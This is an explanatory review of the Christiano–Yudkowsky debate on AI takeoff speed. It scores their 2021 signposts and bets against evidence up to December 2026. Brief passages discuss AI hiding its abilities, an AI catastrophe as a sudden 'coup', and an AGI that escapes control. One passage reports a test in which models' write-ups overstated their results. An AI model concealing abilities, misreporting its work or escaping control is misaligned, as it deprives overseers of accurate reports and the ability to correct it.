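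The next day Yudkowsky turned this into an objection to Christiano's whole essay. The investor Peter Thiel has argued that innovators need to believe in "secrets", things that people could find out but that few yet know. Yudkowsky wrote that Christiano's argument leaves no room for secrets about AGI. It requires everyone with money to know which path leads there and how profitable it is, and to have invested in it as early as possible. Otherwise somebody could spend a billion dollars on the right path before anyone else had spent a hundred million. He said he had written fiction about such a world, where factories for a new vaccine are ready when a pandemic begins, and that "we don't live there". He allowed that the path to AGI might turn out to be crowded, but expected everyone to die in that case too.

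The charge is fair about what the essay needs, but Christiano had evidence that large fields leave few such secrets undiscovered. Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the later session, argued that the work of thousands of contributors to computer science had already tested the idea, and that it had produced very few huge jumps without cruder predecessors. In his view, a jump just as AI begins to speed up its own development would be a "separate, additional miracle". Bensinger objected that whether an efficient algorithm for human-level reasoning exists is a fact about the world, and he could not see how the history of ships and bridges was relevant. Cotra answered that the history shows how often one clever idea greatly improves something that many people are already trying to improve.

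Christiano's own evidence supported him less clearly than he had thought. On 21 September he named machine translation among the fields that advance by "a long slog". In the later session he looked up the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind GPT-3. The transformer had improved English-to-German translation about as much as using 100 times more computing power would have, and English-to-French translation about as much as using ten times more. This surprised him, and he counted it against his view, along with DeepMind's work on predicting the shapes of proteins. He still thought that most of the record supported him and that such jumps would shrink as fields grew.

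He also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research went from $100 billion over all of history to a trillion dollars in a single year, because the field would not have had time to try the obvious ideas. His argument requires investment to have been large for some years.

### Christiano's list of June 2022

On 19 June 2022 Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's long published list of reasons for expecting AI to kill everyone. His reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, contains 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, the latter mostly "stated without argument". Most of the disagreements concern alignment. Christiano does not mention GDP or the doubling test, but several of his points continue the argument about precursors.

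Christiano still thought Yudkowsky's forecast of sharp gains in capability was probably wrong and "clearly overconfident", and he found the idea of hard thresholds even less plausible. He expected AI to do AI research much as people do, and to get better at it gradually. He thought that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to greatly speed up work on alignment. By the time an AI could easily defeat humanity with nanotechnology, he expected, other AIs would already have transformed research or killed everyone in "more boring ways".

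Christiano also argued that an AI is unlikely to hide its abilities and wait, because developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, and this training selects against any system that holds back. He therefore expected that before an AI could design nanotechnology, others would have openly done something slightly less impressive. One commenter doubted that training is thorough enough to weed out every system with a reason to hide. Christiano's argument is strongest for abilities that developers reward directly, which do not include concealment.

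But he granted that there was a good chance an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt "coup", with little opportunity for people to resist. He also thought AI might go from doing a tiny share of the world's intellectual work to doing a large majority of it within a few years. He wrote that most thinkers wildly overestimate how long the world will take to go from feeling a large impact from AI to being unrecognisable. He expected this to take years rather than decades and saw "a real chance that it's months".

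None of this contradicts Christiano's belief in continuous progress. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review of Tom Davidson's report, uses Mount Everest to illustrate how continuous change can still be steep. Every point on its face is only slightly higher than the points a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down it. If the change took only months, though, the takeoff could easily fail the doubling test, and Christiano had always given that outcome substantial probability.

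Christiano had also become less hopeful about what people would do with a warning. Years of visible change before superintelligence would help less if governments used them badly. In his 2018 essay, he imagined that incredibly powerful AI would arrive when everyone was "probably" already freaking out. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that the world was facing Covid without hurrying to build more vaccine factories. In the 2022 list, Christiano wrote that in 2019 he had thought it 50–50 whether humanity would rise to such a challenge, and that Covid had lowered his confidence.

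The most direct challenge to Christiano's view of takeoff came from a commenter who expected AGI to come from a different kind of AI than language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. The commenter thought the dangerous systems would build a model of the world and use it to plan and pursue goals, more as a human brain does. The important interval would then run from when this approach attracts a large share of research to when it can produce an AGI that escapes control. The commenter thought ten years was implausibly long for this interval, but a couple of years was entirely plausible, and so was even "zero years" if the approach gave poor results until one team fixed its problems.

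This repeats Yudkowsky's objection about unknown paths but names a possible path. Steady progress in language models would give no warning if the danger came from elsewhere. Another reader answered that Christiano would not dispute a period of a couple of years, since his own list allowed for months. Replying to a different comment, Christiano expected AI to improve AI in much the same way people do. He would use the pace of human research to estimate how long further progress would take, and his estimate was "months or years, most likely years".

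## The signposts named in 2021 and how they stand in December 2026

Yudkowsky had said that people who reason as Christiano does keep getting "caught flat-footed" by new AI systems. Christiano answered that such a claim needs predictions made in advance, and he offered to bet on almost anything, including revenue from coding models, benchmark scores, wages, robotics, and the price of computing. Yudkowsky mostly declined, saying that he knew little about the years before the end and that over a short period he and Christiano would extend the same trend lines, as any competent forecaster would.

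### A bet only one side could collect

Late in the first session, Yudkowsky and Christiano came close to a bet on the economy. Christiano proposed "10% GDP GWP growth in a year, before doom", which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky thought regulation would make such growth hard to reach, and he wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic year. But as Christiano told him, Yudkowsky could not win the bet unless the world ended before any year of 10% growth.

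Yudkowsky still accepted economic growth as a sign that Christiano might be right. His own model allowed for a year of 10% growth driven by AI too weak to be dangerous, but he said this "sounds much more like Paul's Prophecy is coming true".

In early 2022 Christiano proposed a version of the bet that could be settled slightly before the end. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he gave a 25% chance that automation would bring four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. This condition is easier to meet than the doubling test, because four years at 10% multiply output by only 1.46. Yudkowsky would win once the end looked too close for four such years to happen first, for instance if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano's probability was low because of the deadline, and he called the arrangement "kind of unsatisfying".

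### What each man said would count

On 21 September 2021, as a looser alternative to betting, Christiano and colleagues named observations that would make an onlooker suspect one view or the other was right. They added some in later exchanges.

| Observation | View it favours |
|---|---|
| World output grows 10% in a year because of AI | Christiano's |
| One AGI project costs more than $50 billion | Christiano's, weakly |
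| One AGI project costs about $10 trillion | Christiano's, by about 20 to 1 |
| A company prepares to build a factory that can fully duplicate itself | Christiano's |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Yudkowsky's |
| Performance jumps above the trend for models of a given size | Yudkowsky's |
| AI looks very able but adds little value | Yudkowsky's |

Yudkowsky gave the odds on spending, and added that he might be overestimating how strongly Christiano predicted the larger sum. Christiano's $10 trillion figure covered the whole effort to build transformative AI, including chip factories and data centres. He later said he did not expect anyone to spend that much on training a single model until after people had faced the danger from misaligned AI.

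Yudkowsky also asked what could not happen before a four-year doubling. Christiano named automated researchers that could run 2020-style machine-learning experiments without human help, and AI that passes a competently run Turing test without being economically valuable. He allowed that these could appear at the start of the four years. He expected self-duplicating factories to come after the first four-year doubling, so their absence in 2026 is not evidence against his view.

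The two soon found such signs hard to score. In Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), a later log in the series, Yudkowsky raised EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play. He thought that if the reported gain was real, it was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view". Its predecessor would have needed four times as much play, by one estimate. Christiano found that believable, but he guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, on a problem few people worked on and nobody would pay much to solve. He said a big application of AI that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he tried to name an event, he was told that the present was too unlike the future Christiano had in mind.

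Christiano's answer applies to every row of the table. An event that he gave a 10% chance counts against him only if Yudkowsky gave it a higher chance, and Yudkowsky rarely gave a number.

### Growth and investment

World economic growth shows no sign of an effect from AI. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* of October 2025 put growth at 3.3% in 2024 and forecast 3.2% for 2025 and 3.1% for 2026. Growth in 2026 would have to be more than three times that forecast to reach 10%. Yudkowsky expected this, but it is weak evidence for his view because Christiano did not expect a boom this early either. In 2022 Christiano gave transformative AI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2040.

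Investment has grown much faster. In 2021 Christiano estimated spending on AI research at around $10 billion a year and on hardware research at around $100 billion, and expected the total, including new computing clusters, to reach trillions. He thought revenue would probably be in the trillions too. Yudkowsky called this picture "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together they plan to spend up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025.

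Each of these budgets is well above $50 billion, but none is for a single AGI project. The money pays for data centres that serve customers and train many models, and for things unrelated to AI. Spending passed Yudkowsky's $50 billion threshold some time ago if a company's whole building programme counts as one project. If only the cost of developing one system counts, these figures can't show whether anyone has reached it. The $10 trillion mark is far off either way, since the four companies together would need more than 13 years to spend that much at their 2026 rate.

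The AI industry's rapid growth favours Christiano, who had said that low growth would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view. But the revenue he expected has yet to appear. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, less than 0.05% of world output (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*).

That gap is relevant to the last row of the table, where Christiano said he would start to suspect Yudkowsky was right if AI "looks really smart but it's just not adding much value". AI now does difficult intellectual work and barely shows up in world output, but its customers pay tens of billions of dollars a year for it. Christiano admitted in 2021 that this sign would need a lot of work to define, and nobody set an income level below which AI would count as adding little value.

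### Coding tools, Nvidia and driverless cars

Christiano guessed that Codex would quickly reach an annual revenue below $10 million, which would then double every year. Even if it had started at $10 million in 2021, its revenue would have been at most $160 million in 2025. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its own coding tool, Claude Code, had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue six months after its public release (*Anthropic acquires Bun as Claude Code reaches $1B milestone*).

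The market for coding tools grew far faster than Christiano guessed. Yudkowsky had named them as a likely place for a jump in income, though he also said he would have no right to be surprised if they stagnated for five years. Christiano's broader claim was that an AI product's value would be modest compared with the money spent developing it. Income of a billion dollars a year does not refute that claim when the company earning it spends billions on research.

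His forecast for Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, also went wrong. He thought that Nvidia sold its chips for about ten times their cost, that rivals would erode this markup, and that its shares would lag those of other companies exposed to AI. He had lost the same bet the year before. Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026) that Nvidia had quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion. It kept 56% of its revenue as profit, so it has not lost its pricing power.

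Yudkowsky made no competing forecast, but he remarked that a markup like Nvidia's seemed "pretty un-Paul-ish", because Christiano expects investors to crowd into anything that profitable. Investors have had five years to do so, and Christiano's argument about precursors relies on the same expectation, so Nvidia's results weaken that argument a little.

Driverless cars are the clearest case of deployment lag. Yudkowsky imagined that the company that ends the world could also build a true self-driving car, but that regulators would not have approved it until a few years later. Christiano expected such cars to be in wide use well before then. By November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was giving more than half a million rides a week. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reported the company's own finding that its cars had 82% fewer injury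 crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. California nevertheless barred the cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

The regulator's ban on cars with a much better safety record seems to support Yudkowsky only in part, because it followed real failures. Several cars drove into a construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The lag comes partly from the law and partly from cars that still can't handle every situation. Yudkowsky called such cars almost worthless in 2021, but that is no longer true now that they give half a million rides a week.

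### Trend breaks and automated research

Cotra suggested that strong upward breaks in benchmark trends should count as evidence for Yudkowsky's view, especially breaks in the relation between a model's size and its performance. Christiano agreed that any big break of that kind would be significant evidence. He expected ordinary progress most of the time, with perhaps one innovation in each important task that improved performance as much as making the model ten times larger.

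The best candidate so far appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The evaluation group METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown.

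However, METR measured the trend over calendar time, while Cotra and Christiano cared most about how it related to model size. A sudden increase in spending could produce a faster fall without breaking the trend they had in mind. Christiano also predicts an acceleration once AI begins to help with AI research. The finding is evidence against the view that steady progress would continue at its old pace, but it would clearly favour Yudkowsky only if a few unexpected ideas caused most of the acceleration.

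Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought GPT-3's apparent lack of understanding would go away, but they also disagreed about what that would take. Yudkowsky expected it to take "a big architectural innovation, not Stack More Layers", while Christiano thought more layers and perhaps a different training objective would be enough. They tried to agree on what counted as big, and by Yudkowsky's ratings the field was already making more than one big change a year. Later language models have mostly kept GPT-3's basic design, but developers now also train them by trial and error to reason at length before answering. Christiano could describe this training as a new objective, while Yudkowsky could describe it as a new ingredient.

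On automated research, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but already knew of the method.

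Christiano's forecast ruled out AI that can do an easier task, running 2020-style experiments unaided. The models in Epoch AI's test ran many experiments, even if they learned little from them. Whether they meet his description depends on how much judgement a "researcher" needs. If they do, his view requires a four-year GDP doubling to be starting about now.

Yudkowsky pointed out that the Turing test condition can't separate the two views, because he did not expect AI to pass a full test before the end either. AI that earns billions of dollars from coding also fails the condition that it should have no economic value.

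### The Olympiad forecast

Yudkowsky and Christiano both put numbers on only one of their disagreements, which was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which the best secondary-school students attempt six problems over two days. In November 2021 Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised at all if AI won gold in 2024. Christiano gave that about a 1% chance, and gave a win by the end of 2025 under 4%. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% for 2025, after hearing that the forecasting site Metaculus put it at about 8%.

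Christiano then looked up past problems and medal thresholds and found that four solved problems out of six had earned gold more often than he remembered. In February 2022 he posted the final terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*:

- **Gold medal:** he gave 8%, and Yudkowsky 16%, to an AI built before the contest winning gold under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025.
- **Hardest problem:** he gave 4% to an AI solving it in one of those years. Yudkowsky gave no figure.

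The "hardest" problem was normally problem 6. It was problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). Christiano thought AI was more likely to win gold than to solve the hardest problem, because it had four yearly attempts and in one of those years most of the problems might happen to suit a machine.

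Yudkowsky and Christiano had staked their credibility on the outcome. Yudkowsky had given a gold twice the probability Christiano had, so a gold would earn him one bit of credit, or a factor of two. Without one, Christiano would gain a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. One commenter objected that nobody should double their trust in Yudkowsky's whole outlook because of a question neither man had studied closely, and suggested a factor of 1.05 instead. Christiano agreed that doubling was unreasonable as a general rule.

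He also said in advance that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. If AI won gold in only some years and could not solve the hardest problems, he would raise both by less. He did not think the result would be much evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on automated theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate.

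In July 2024 Google's AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. It solved problem 6 but not problem 3. Christiano's rule counts problem 3 as the hardest when it is combinatorics and problem 6 is algebra, as was the case that year, so AlphaProof did not solve the hardest problem.

A year later OpenAI and Google each announced a language model that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the company's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. A commenter on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had promised to concede or claim victory depending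 on whether there was a credible public announcement of such a result. The market later resolved to yes, and a reader of Christiano's post reported that he had confirmed it.

Yudkowsky therefore won on the gold medal. Neither model solved problem 6, so Christiano's more confident forecast, about the hardest problem, also held.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) attributes much of the gold to an unusual set of problems. On a difficulty scale kept by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, the five solved problems scored 25 or less and the unsolved one scored 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems that easy. Existing systems had already solved problems at least as hard as those five, and Epoch AI judged that the new models had improved mainly in reliability, since they had to produce complete proofs in a single submission. Christiano had raised his estimate to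 8% after considering a similar route to gold. These findings make the medal weaker evidence of a jump in ability, but both men knew when they made their forecasts that the difficulty of the problems varies between contests.

Yudkowsky had also predicted that AI would take less and less time to go from just managing a narrow task to beating the best humans at it. AI went from silver to gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in one year, which fits that prediction, but Christiano also expected such progress to take years instead of the decades it took in chess. Yudkowsky had worried that with a forecast like this, both of them would claim the data had proved them right.

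### Short timelines and the doubling test

The best evidence that takeoff will fail the doubling test may be that very powerful AI is approaching. If output grew by 19% a year from January 2027, it would take until the end of 2030 to double. A four-year doubling could finish sooner only if growth were faster. For example, growth was ordinary in 2025 and 2026, so output would have to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028 to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2028.

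When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, one commenter argued that takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition. The commenter reasoned that superintelligence would double world output in a year or less, so a slow takeoff would require weaker AI to spread through the economy and double output before then. There would not be enough time for that if superintelligence is only a few years away.

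Christiano had largely accepted the point in 2021. Yudkowsky asked whether his prediction would change if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano answered that important assumptions behind it would then have failed and he "wouldn't put much stock in it". In a later comment he guessed that if the end came within ten years, takeoff would be very fast, taking perhaps a year at the median and very likely at least two months. He still expected it to be much more gradual than Yudkowsky did. At the time he reconciled this with his prediction by doubting the short timelines, and did not think the arguments for them justified even a 20% chance of the end coming within ten years.

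The argument also assumes that superintelligence would double output almost at once. If factories and power plants took several more years to build, a four-year doubling could still come first, even if superintelligence arrived before 2030.
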